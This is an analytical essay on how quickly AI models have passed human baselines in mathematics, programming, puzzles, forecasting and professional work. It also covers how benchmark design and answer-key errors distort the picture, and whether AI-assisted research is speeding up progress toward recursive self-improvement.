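For an unsolved problem, the human baseline is the best known result. One of the first systematic comparisons used AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which language models write and revise programs that search for solutions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians had tried it on 67 problems by May 2025. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in 8. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, thought an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months. With AlphaEvolve, his team needed a day or two for each, often outside its own fields.

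General-purpose chatbots then began to solve problems left by Paul Erdős, a mathematician who posed hundreds of them. These problems are a loose human baseline, because some had attracted little attention and others already had published solutions. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, wrote in May that progress had been astoundingly fast but that the systems were still mostly reusing published techniques. By August, according to Quanta Magazine, many mathematicians were speaking of a phase transition in what the models could do.

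#### The Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a solution to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven $1 million prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down. The proof shows that it can, with some quantity in the equations growing without limit in a finite time.

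Mathematicians believe the proof is correct. OpenAI also wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and the code passed. But the 166-page paper is so hard to follow that mathematicians have learned little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before considering a prize.

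About 10,000 copies of OpenAI's model worked on the problem for 88 hours, and NPR puts the cost at $6–10 million. Comparing those 88 hours with 90 years of human effort would be misleading, because mathematicians expected this to be the next Millennium problem solved, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were close to a solution, using AI tools themselves. OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours that two of the problems had been solved. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew more about his approach than it admitted, but OpenAI denies having used the pair's prompts or proofs.

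OpenAI also tried its model on every other open Millennium problem and a few others, and those attempts accounted for more than half of the text the model generated. Announcements of this kind show what a model can do on the problems it solves, but they don't give its success rate.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

Progress was even faster on the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero and, through those zeros, how the prime numbers are spread out. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the known minimum share of zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American commented that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

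On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library certified it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, two of which have been proved unable to accept a false argument. Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem, so people confirmed that separately. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a more general version.

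According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his grasp of some of the mathematics. The Clay Institute has not decided whether its rules allow a prize for the proof.

The mathematician Daniel Litt warned against reading too much into the July 2025 Olympiad results (quoted in Willison 2025). He noted that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He also saw no sign that AI would soon prove the Riemann hypothesis, but an AI proof came sixteen months later. Models went from the level of the best students to that of the best professionals without stalling, at least on problems that someone had already stated precisely.

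Mathematics also involves asking powerful questions and opening up new fields, and Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can do either. Patel answers that models solved a Millennium problem without that ability. Both are right, so there is no single date for "human level at mathematics" either. The blog Noahpinion points out that models went from being unable to add to beating every living mathematician on some problems in about three years, and that nobody counts this as an intelligence explosion.

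### Competitive programming

Codeforces, a website that holds programming contests, rates its members much as chess federations do, so a model's rating can be compared with those of a large group of people. Developers estimate a model's rating by running it on past contests. The first four figures in the table come from OpenAI and the last from Google.

| System | Announced | Rating | Share of human competitors below it |
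|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 392 | Under 5% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 808 | 11% |
| o1 | September 2024 | 1673 | 89% |
| o3 | December 2024 | 2724 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 3455 | All but a handful |

Models gained about 30 points a month between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 270 a month between GPT-4o and o3, and 50 a month after that. The fast period began when OpenAI started using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. The models rose from the 11th percentile to the 99.8th in seven months.

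The slowdown came near the top of the human range, which fits the view that models learn mainly by imitation. But these models learned largely from programs that a computer can test, and that view predicts little slowing on such work. Two developers' estimates, from different contests, are also too few to settle the matter.

The best human competitors are far above the 99.8th percentile. In 2024 Gennady Korotkevich became the first person to pass a rating of 4000. By the usual formula, a program rated 3455 would beat someone rated 4000 about 4% of the time. So models covered most of the human range in seven months but had not covered the rest fourteen months later. An OpenAI system was already ahead in a different format, the 2025 world finals for university teams, where it solved all 12 problems in the allotted five hours and the best human team solved 11.

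### Abstract puzzles

In ARC-AGI-2, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, each puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The foundation tried the puzzles on more than 400 members of the public, who averaged 60%, and kept only the puzzles that at least two people had solved.

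Models scored 3.0% in May 2025, about 16% in July, 38% in November, 54% in December and 72.9% in February 2026. In nine months they went from almost nothing to above the average test-taker, with no sign of a pause around 60%. It is unclear how much of the human range this covers, because the average gives little information about the weakest and strongest individuals.

A month later the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal, and the score depends partly on how many actions the player takes compared with people who are new to the game. People can finish every game. The best model scored about 0.5% in March 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July.

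The foundation ran GPT-6 Astra on this test in two set-ups, and both scores date from 3 September. The model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which the foundation uses for every developer's models. It scored 99.9% with software that uses features designed by OpenAI to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game. Only the first score is comparable with the earlier ones. The 37-point gap shows how much a result can depend on the software around a model, which a person playing the same games doesn't need.

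### Forecasting and professional work

ForecastBench, a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares how well models and people predict real events. In 2024 the institute asked 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, 200 questions. The test uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

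In the institute's first results, no model clearly beat the median member of the public, but by October 2025 many did. Adjusted for question difficulty, GPT-4 scored 0.131, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower is better. The best models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, a rate that would close the remaining gap of 0.020 in about fifteen months. The institute projected that they would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. On that projection, models would take about two years to go from the public's level to the superforecasters', and their progress has not so far slowed at the public's level.

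OpenAI's GDPval covers a wider range of work. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, wrote tasks from their own jobs, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing, and completed them. Other professionals compared their work with a model's without knowing which was which. GPT-4o, from May 2024, won or tied 12% of the comparisons, and Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, won or tied 48%. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

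Scores rose at least as fast after passing 50% as before. However, parity is above 50% when ties count in the model's favour. If a fifth of comparisons were ties, two equally good professionals would each win or tie 60% of the time. The human baseline is also one piece of work by one person, so a high score doesn't mean that the model beats the best people in the occupation.

In September 2025, OpenAI reported that AI nearly matched professionals on GDPval, whose tasks come with full instructions and all the necessary files. A month later, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index, which tested AI systems on 240 complete projects that freelancers had done for paying clients, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. The best system produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them.

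For long projects, even the human baseline is uncertain. One Useful Thing cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone for 14 hours, at a cost of $251, and built a software package that would take a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. The upper estimate is more than eight times the lower, a gap that equals about a year of progress if the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months.

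### Slower crossings

OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Most of the tasks take a person a few minutes. Computer-science students who hadn't seen the tasks before completed 72% of them. The best model completed 12% in April 2024, 38% in January 2025 and 61% in September 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the students in February 2026, with just under 73%. The rise from 12% to the students' level took 22 months, which was slower than on the puzzles.

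Models have further to go in open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. A run with an OpenAI model on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they suggest that the agents could run experiments but had difficulty deciding what to try and interpreting the results.

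Self-driving cars, which mostly use other kinds of AI, show how long passing through human level can take when a task has many rare situations. In a 2004 race across the Mojave Desert, the best driverless car covered 7 of 142 miles. Five cars finished a similar course the next year, but Waymo did not run a taxi service without drivers in several cities until the 2020s. By January 2025, its cars had driven 56.7 million miles with 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same kind of roads, according to a study by Waymo staff. The human baseline is an average that includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and the cars kept to areas that Waymo had mapped. More than twenty years after the desert race, there was still no comparison with the most careful human drivers.

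### Why tests make crossings look fast

A benchmark is useful only if current models fail most of it and later ones might pass, so designers aim slightly above the best existing model. Suppose the invented models from earlier, which gain 10 points a year, have reached 400 in contract negotiation, where people range from 300 to 600. Someone then writes a test with questions ranging in difficulty from 405 to 420. Two years later, models pass the whole test, having covered 20 of the 300 points in the human range. It would look as though they had crossed the entire range, because people at 380 would fail every question and people at 450 would answer all of them.

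In February 2026 models scored above the average person on one ARC test, and in March they scored almost zero on the next. Scores fell because the foundation behind the tests had looked for tasks that people still found easy and models found hard, not because models had become worse at puzzles. Choosing such tasks created a new gap for models to close.

Building a test from questions that a model has failed can also make the model appear to improve by chance. Suppose that a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly on any attempt, and a designer keeps the 700 or so that it gets wrong. The model's initial score on the new test is zero by construction, but the same model will score about 30% if it takes the test again.

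These effects shorten the time between a benchmark's launch and its top score. They matter less when the human baselines are far apart, as on Codeforces, where ratings range from beginners to the world's best competitor. Models passed most Codeforces members in seven months, which is therefore stronger evidence that they cross the human range quickly than the fourteen months on FrontierMath Tier 4.

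### Wrong answers in the key

Mistakes in an answer key can make progress appear to stop. If a fraction *f* of the questions have a wrong answer in the key, and a model that solves a question never matches the wrong answer by accident, then

measured score = (1 − f) × true score

and a perfect model levels off at 1 − f. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of its problems. If every one of those errors had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, nobody could have scored more than 58%. Many were probably less serious, but anyone who had seen models stall at 60% or 70% on the old version might have blamed the models.

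Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, reached a false plateau near expert level. Untrained people scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%. GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86% in March 2023. For more than a year after that, leading models scored between 86% and 89%, until o1 reached 92% in September 2024. This plateau doesn't show that progress fades as models approach expert level, because errors in the test limited the scores. Aryo Gema and colleagues checked thousands of the questions in 2024 and estimated that 6.5% had errors, so even a flawless model would be expected to score little more than 93.5%. The same errors did not affect the expert estimate, which came mostly from results on the original exams.

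When people and models take the same flawed test, its errors lower both scores but usually don't change which is higher. The date when a model passes people is therefore more reliable than the shape of the score curve around that date.

OpenAI has found similar problems twice in SWE-bench, a set of real software faults that a model must repair. In 2024 it asked 93 programmers to review 1,699 of the tasks and discarded 68% of those tasks, mainly because the instructions were too vague or the automatic checks could reject good repairs. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original version to 33% on the new 500-task version, SWE-bench Verified, partly because the remaining tasks were easier.

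In February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 of those 500 tasks that models often failed, and found that the checks for at least 59% of them rejected correct repairs. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set, so the highest score a model could fairly earn is near 84%. The best models had risen slowly from 75% to 81% over the previous six months, and a plateau so close to that limit could hide real progress. The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates scores and means that a gain could come from memory.

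### No single date for human level

The table collects the tasks for which there are two human baselines. The dates are those of the first known score above each baseline.

| Task | Lower baseline | Date passed | Higher baseline | Date passed | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Student who dislikes mathematics | June 2022 | Olympiad medallist | September 2024 | 2.3 years |
| MMLU | Untrained people | 2020 | Estimated expert | September 2024 | About 4 years |
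| Codeforces | 11th percentile | May 2024 | 99.8th percentile | December 2024 | 7 months |
| ForecastBench | Median member of the public | By October 2025 | Median superforecaster | Not by October 2025 | About 2 years (projected) |

These times are shorter than the full crossing times because none of the higher baselines represents the best person in the world. Even so, they are far shorter than the decades programs took in chess and Go. Patel argues that models have gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years wherever a computer can check the answers and a model can practise thousands of times. Mathematics fits that claim, and competitive programming nearly does. Driving and computer use fit it less well, although a developer can measure success at both.

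The date when models start to cross the human range varies as much as the time they take to cross it. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, describes a common-sense test with questions such as how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan after three minutes. Advanced high-school students get about 75% right. Models of o1's generation got about half that, even though o1 had passed an Olympiad medallist on MATH, so test results could support calling o1 either superhuman or worse than a teenager. The first models reached the students' level on the common-sense test only around March 2026.

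Models take longer still to match people at whole jobs, because most jobs need several such abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that models are still worse than people at almost everything, and that well-defined coding tasks are a small fraction of the information-technology sector, which is about 1% of the economy. As an example of this unevenness, he says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium problem but can't replace his video editor. He still expects superhuman AI by 2030.

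## Whether the overall trend has changed slope as models near human level

Models reach human level at different times on different tasks, so no single test can show whether AI progress as a whole speeds up or slows down near human level. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon each draw on a wider range of tasks. Both began to rise faster in 2024, and neither has clearly flattened since.

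### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. The new pace has held. Epoch later estimated it at 14 points a year, and scores rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

METR's estimates from January 2026 depend on where the data start.

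| Data used | Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first two periods include the third, so progress before 2024 must have been slower than their averages suggest. The 89-day figure is probably a little too short. METR's March 2026 correction would lengthen it to about 93 days, and most later estimates are near four months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR first estimated one doubling every seven months. It noted then that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points.

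The two measures agree on the size of the change. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, cites Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, the horizon should have doubled every seven and a half months at the earlier pace of about 8 points a year, and should now double every four months at 15 points a year. Both figures are close to METR's, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the index and the horizon both depend heavily on tests of programming and mathematics.

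### New training methods or nearness to human level

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of progress. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a flexible curve that fits past data well but predicts badly.

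Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. Separate straight lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for all other models predicted these measures best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the exact rate.

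The exception was WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted those results best. Developers had not concentrated their reinforcement learning on this kind of work, which may explain the steady pace. But only about a year of the WeirdML data came from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a modest change in slope.

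Progress sped up at about the same time on the broad index, in mathematics and in software. If nearness to human level had caused the speed-up, it should have come at different dates on different tasks, because models were closer to human level on some than on others. In spring 2024, leading models were close to expert level on MMLU but near the 11th percentile on Codeforces, and they could complete only very short tasks in METR's tests. New training methods explain the speed-up better, because developers introduced them everywhere at once and applied them most heavily where a computer can check the answers.

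The dates don't match perfectly, since Epoch AI estimates that the break came in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview. But such an estimate can easily be off by several months, and developers may have been using reinforcement learning on code before they used it to produce long reasoning. Epoch AI also points out that several things changed in those months, including how much computation models used while answering, so the term "reasoning models" partly stands for all of these changes. Lewis may also be right to suspect that the way the scales join different tests created some of the speed-up.

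### Beyond METR's longest tasks

Models' time horizons became hard to measure as they reached the length of a working day, because the measurement requires tasks that a model often fails, and METR had few left. Lee (2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The upper end is 3.7 doublings above the lower, so the uncertainty equals about 15 months of progress.

Some forecasters used the ECI to extend the curve. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, converts the gain from Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview into 2.86 doublings of the horizon within two months. Starting from 12 hours, that gives 87 hours, more than two working weeks. METR reported only "at least 16 hours", which neither confirms nor refutes the 87-hour estimate.

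In November 2026 METR published results from a larger set of tasks, some much longer and some more open-ended, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main result from the news site The Information: recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

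The increase from 12 hours in February 2026 to 40 hours in September is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. The sets of tasks differ, so this is only a rough check, but it gives no sign that the trend has sped up or slowed down. It also makes the 87 hours for Mythos Preview look too high, since Astra came out five months later and reached only 40. A large gain on the ECI may not increase the length of tasks a model can complete as reliably as the rule of thumb implies.

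### Forecasts of a flattening curve

METR's time horizon more than doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, in the winter of 2025–26. Many people expect AI's exponential growth to end soon, and in early 2026 a team from the Wharton School fitted several curves to METR's data and predicted that the horizon would level off. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* compares that forecast with the next model released, which did not follow the flattening curve.

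The usual flattening curve is the logistic, which looks exponential at first and then approaches a ceiling K. If *h* is the horizon, then

growth rate of *h* = k · (1 − h/K)

where k is the growth rate far below the ceiling. When *h* has reached a tenth of K, growth is only a tenth slower than it was at the start, so a doubling time of four months has become 4.4. METR (2026) says that its error bars have usually been a factor of about two in each direction, far too wide to reveal such a change. About 13 months later, *h* reaches half of K and growth has fallen by half. Only then does the slowdown become obvious, so a logistic curve fitted any earlier gets its ceiling mostly from noise in the last few points.

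Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives other cases in which forecasters repeatedly predicted that a trend would level off and were wrong. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would stabilize, and official forecasters kept expecting each year's growth in solar power to be the last. He accepts that some trends do level off. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, because nobody would pay for the next generation. But someone who understood engines and budgets could have predicted that limit, and he thinks forecasters who expect AI to level off should name a comparable one.

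For people who have no such model, Alexander proposes a rule called Lindy's law, that a process about which we know nothing will probably last about as long again as it has already lasted. If a trend is *a* years old, the chance that it lasts at least *x* more years is

a / (a + x)

The trend is seven years old if dated from 2019. On that basis, it has an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two.

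The answer depends on which trend we mean. Alexander's rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and the present slope dates only from 2024. If it is two and a half years old, the chance that it changes in either direction within two years is 2/4.5, or 44%. The rule is a good reply to the claim that the curve must be about to bend, but it gives little support to forecasts that extend the current slope for a decade.

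### Shorter horizons inside OpenAI and Google

All of these trends come from tests. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares them with company records of how often AI agents finish real research tasks without help. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure adjusts for tasks that were ambiguous, impossible or spoiled by faulty tools.

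An estimate based on the ECI is 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The scenario *AI 2027* forecast that AI would by now be completing tasks that take several months, which is too high by a factor of more than 100.

Part of this gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert who knows the field might be up to ten times as fast, and OpenAI's estimates are for work its own researchers would do. Removing the full factor of ten leaves a three- or fourfold gap, which is seven or eight months of progress at one doubling every four months. A constant gap of any size only delays the trend, and even a hundredfold gap is fewer than seven doublings.

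Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. In an earlier guest post for the blog Noahpinion, he had put it at roughly 15 minutes for the first seven months of the year, with July no better than the average.

OpenAI's own summary of the same year, *Research acceleration*, updated in November, sounds very different. It reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed alone doubled between March and October. Both descriptions can be correct. The table applies METR's formula to OpenAI's success rates, treating every task as if it had the middle length of its group.

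| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than in METR's tests, while the 80% horizon would have taken about a year and a half to double. The calculation is rough, especially for the 80% horizon, which lies well below the shortest tasks used here, but its result is close to Naam's figure. The disagreement arises because agents became much more likely to finish long tasks but hardly more reliable on short ones.

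In METR's tests, by contrast, the 80% horizon has grown about as fast as the 50% horizon. In real work, agents also fail for reasons that have little to do with a task's length, such as a vague request or a missing permission. If one task in ten fails for such reasons, an agent must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate even as ability rises. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at public prices, reached $2,400 in October, 62% more than in September.

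Naam's evidence is therefore strong against the claim that AI can already do research alone for hours, but weaker against the claim that its ability is still growing. It covers a few months at one company and nine minutes of work at another. Success rates also varied by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

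#### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November report included tasks that a program can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied how AI agents handle open-ended research, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

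Because none of the designs was useful, METR can't yet say whether models are getting closer to producing useful ones.

An earlier METR experiment measured partial progress on a real research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the record from March 2026.

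According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no gains beyond random noise, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At the estimated price of human work, $10,000 would have bought a 4% gain. METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an agent achieve equal gains, was at most $3,300 for these models. The newer models did better than the older ones, but two small gains are too few to fit a trend.

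### When AI does the research

Human-level AI would directly change the slope only through its work in research, because a system that matches AI researchers adds to the research effort behind the next system. A system that matches lawyers, by contrast, makes legal advice cheaper. The slope could therefore change near human level even if the gain from each unit of input stayed the same.

In their safety plan for DeepMind, Shah and colleagues use an equation from the economics of growth to describe this feedback. In a common notation, it is

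(dA/dt) / A = θ · I^λ · A^(−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much a given amount of computation achieves, and the left side is the rate at which A grows. I is the research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but if it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder further improvements get as the software gets better.

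The ratio of the two is the return to research:

r = λ / β

Software improves at a constant rate only if research effort grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. Each doubling of effort yields *r* doublings of efficiency.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. I therefore grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

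growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

If *r* is above 1, then λ is larger than β, and each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last, so growth speeds up. With β = 1 and *r* = 1.2, that factor is 0.87. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many would fit into about 31 months. In practice, growth would continue until it met some physical limit. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

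Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of *r* = 0.83 for chess programs (standard error 0.15). At that value, with β = 1, each doubling would take about an eighth longer than the one before. But the 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 1.12, so even the chess data don't rule out runaway growth. The value for language models may be different, because their developers learn mostly from expensive experiments.

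A value of 0.83 would still allow a much steeper trend if the number of chips kept growing. Suppose the computation available for running AI researchers grows at a rate *g*. Software efficiency then settles at a growth rate of

g · r / (1 − r)

which is 4.9 times *g* when *r* is 0.83. Human researchers whose numbers grew at the same rate would produce only 0.83 times *g*. The feedback would stop if the chips stopped, so it would not be an explosion in the strict sense, but a plot of capability against time would turn sharply upward.

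#### How bottlenecks weaken the loop

The equation assumes that AI does all the research and that additional researchers have what they need. Astral Codex Ten's review of Davidson's takeoff model illustrates how large the effect might be if both assumptions held. If 20,000 people take two years to double the efficiency of AI software, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If doubling became a hundred times harder, it would take 4 million. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so a company that had trained a human-level AI researcher could run perhaps 100 million copies and finish the work within weeks.

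But those copies might spend most of their time waiting for a training run to finish or a new chip factory to open. Davidson represents this with a parameter from economics, ρ, that says how easily one kind of work can replace another. If AI does a share *a* of the tasks and people do the rest, then

research = (a · M^ρ + (1 − a) · H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where M is the amount of AI work and H the amount of human work, both set to 1 at the start. Davidson takes ρ = −0.5 from similar cases in the economy. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI work raises research only fourfold, because the human half holds everything back. If AI can do nine-tenths of them, the limit is a hundredfold.

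The last few tasks therefore matter most. If they all depended on models passing the same hidden threshold, such as being able to judge which experiment is worth running, the slope would rise abruptly rather than in steps.

### Has the feedback begun?

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data from August to October 2026. METR's report, published on 5 November, used the company's own version of the ECI. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's broader judgment that the company was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI improves its successors.)

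METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speedup. If the contributions add up, that help raised the pace by about 70% of the old rate, and everything else raised it by about 20%.

The evidence for this is weaker than the headline figure suggests. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the gain, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would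 help others go faster, and agreed that AI was speeding up the research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much".

Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its pace. According to thezvi, the company put the speed-up at 1.5 or more when it released Opus 5.5 and at 1.7 for Haiku 5.5, and METR's 1.9 is higher partly because it also includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. METR has also criticised Anthropic's method. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that a public risk report from August understated the acceleration. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier report relied too heavily on a small staff survey and overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

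Surveys are a poor guide to the size of the effect. Anthropic's employees reported that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If the whole company had become that much more productive, its progress would have sped up far more than twofold. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, since people gave them quickly and one person's gain on some tasks doesn't carry over to everything the company does.

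Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started instead from the company's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. This assumes that each line is as useful as before, which is doubtful when code takes almost no effort to write. Some of his colleagues disagree with him.

#### Why the public trend looks steady

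The best public ECI score has kept rising at about 15 points a year, although Anthropic may be progressing twice as fast. One reason is that the index follows the best model from any company. Naam notes that much of Anthropic's acceleration in public results came from catching up with its rivals, which raises the company's slope but not the frontier's. Another reason is that Anthropic's strongest models were not public. From released models alone, thezvi concedes, one could describe the record as a single step up at Mythos with no lasting change in pace. If the acceleration is real and general, it should become visible as other companies' models and Anthropic's unreleased ones come out.

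The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas offer a different explanation, that companies have been paying more for each unit of progress. According to Noahpinion, they find that rising spending and other inputs account for much of the acceleration, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This only partly contradicts METR. Even with faster growth in training computation ruled out at one company, its spending on staff, data, experiments and the agents themselves could still have contributed to the acceleration.

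#### How far the loop is from sustaining itself

A doubling of pace is a change of slope, not runaway growth, which requires each improvement to raise research output by enough to produce a larger improvement next time. Naam estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His reasons are that AI can complete only short stretches of research alone, each improvement makes the next one harder, and further progress needs ever more computation and money. Anthropic's figures also supported him in September, since Claude took part in or led over 90% of research tasks but completed none autonomously.

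The growth equation helps to interpret such a claim. Let ε be the percentage by which research effort rises when the software becomes 1% more efficient. Under full automation with fixed chips, ε is 1, and at present it is smaller. The loop sustains itself only if

r · ε > 1

If Naam's loop strength corresponds to this product, it is now between 0.1 and 0.2. With *r* at 0.83, doubling the efficiency of the software would then raise research effort by only 9% to 18%. Full automation would multiply ε by four to eight without changing *r*. So the loop could come close to sustaining itself once AI can do the remaining tasks, even if the gap is large today. How soon AI can do those tasks matters more than the present gap.

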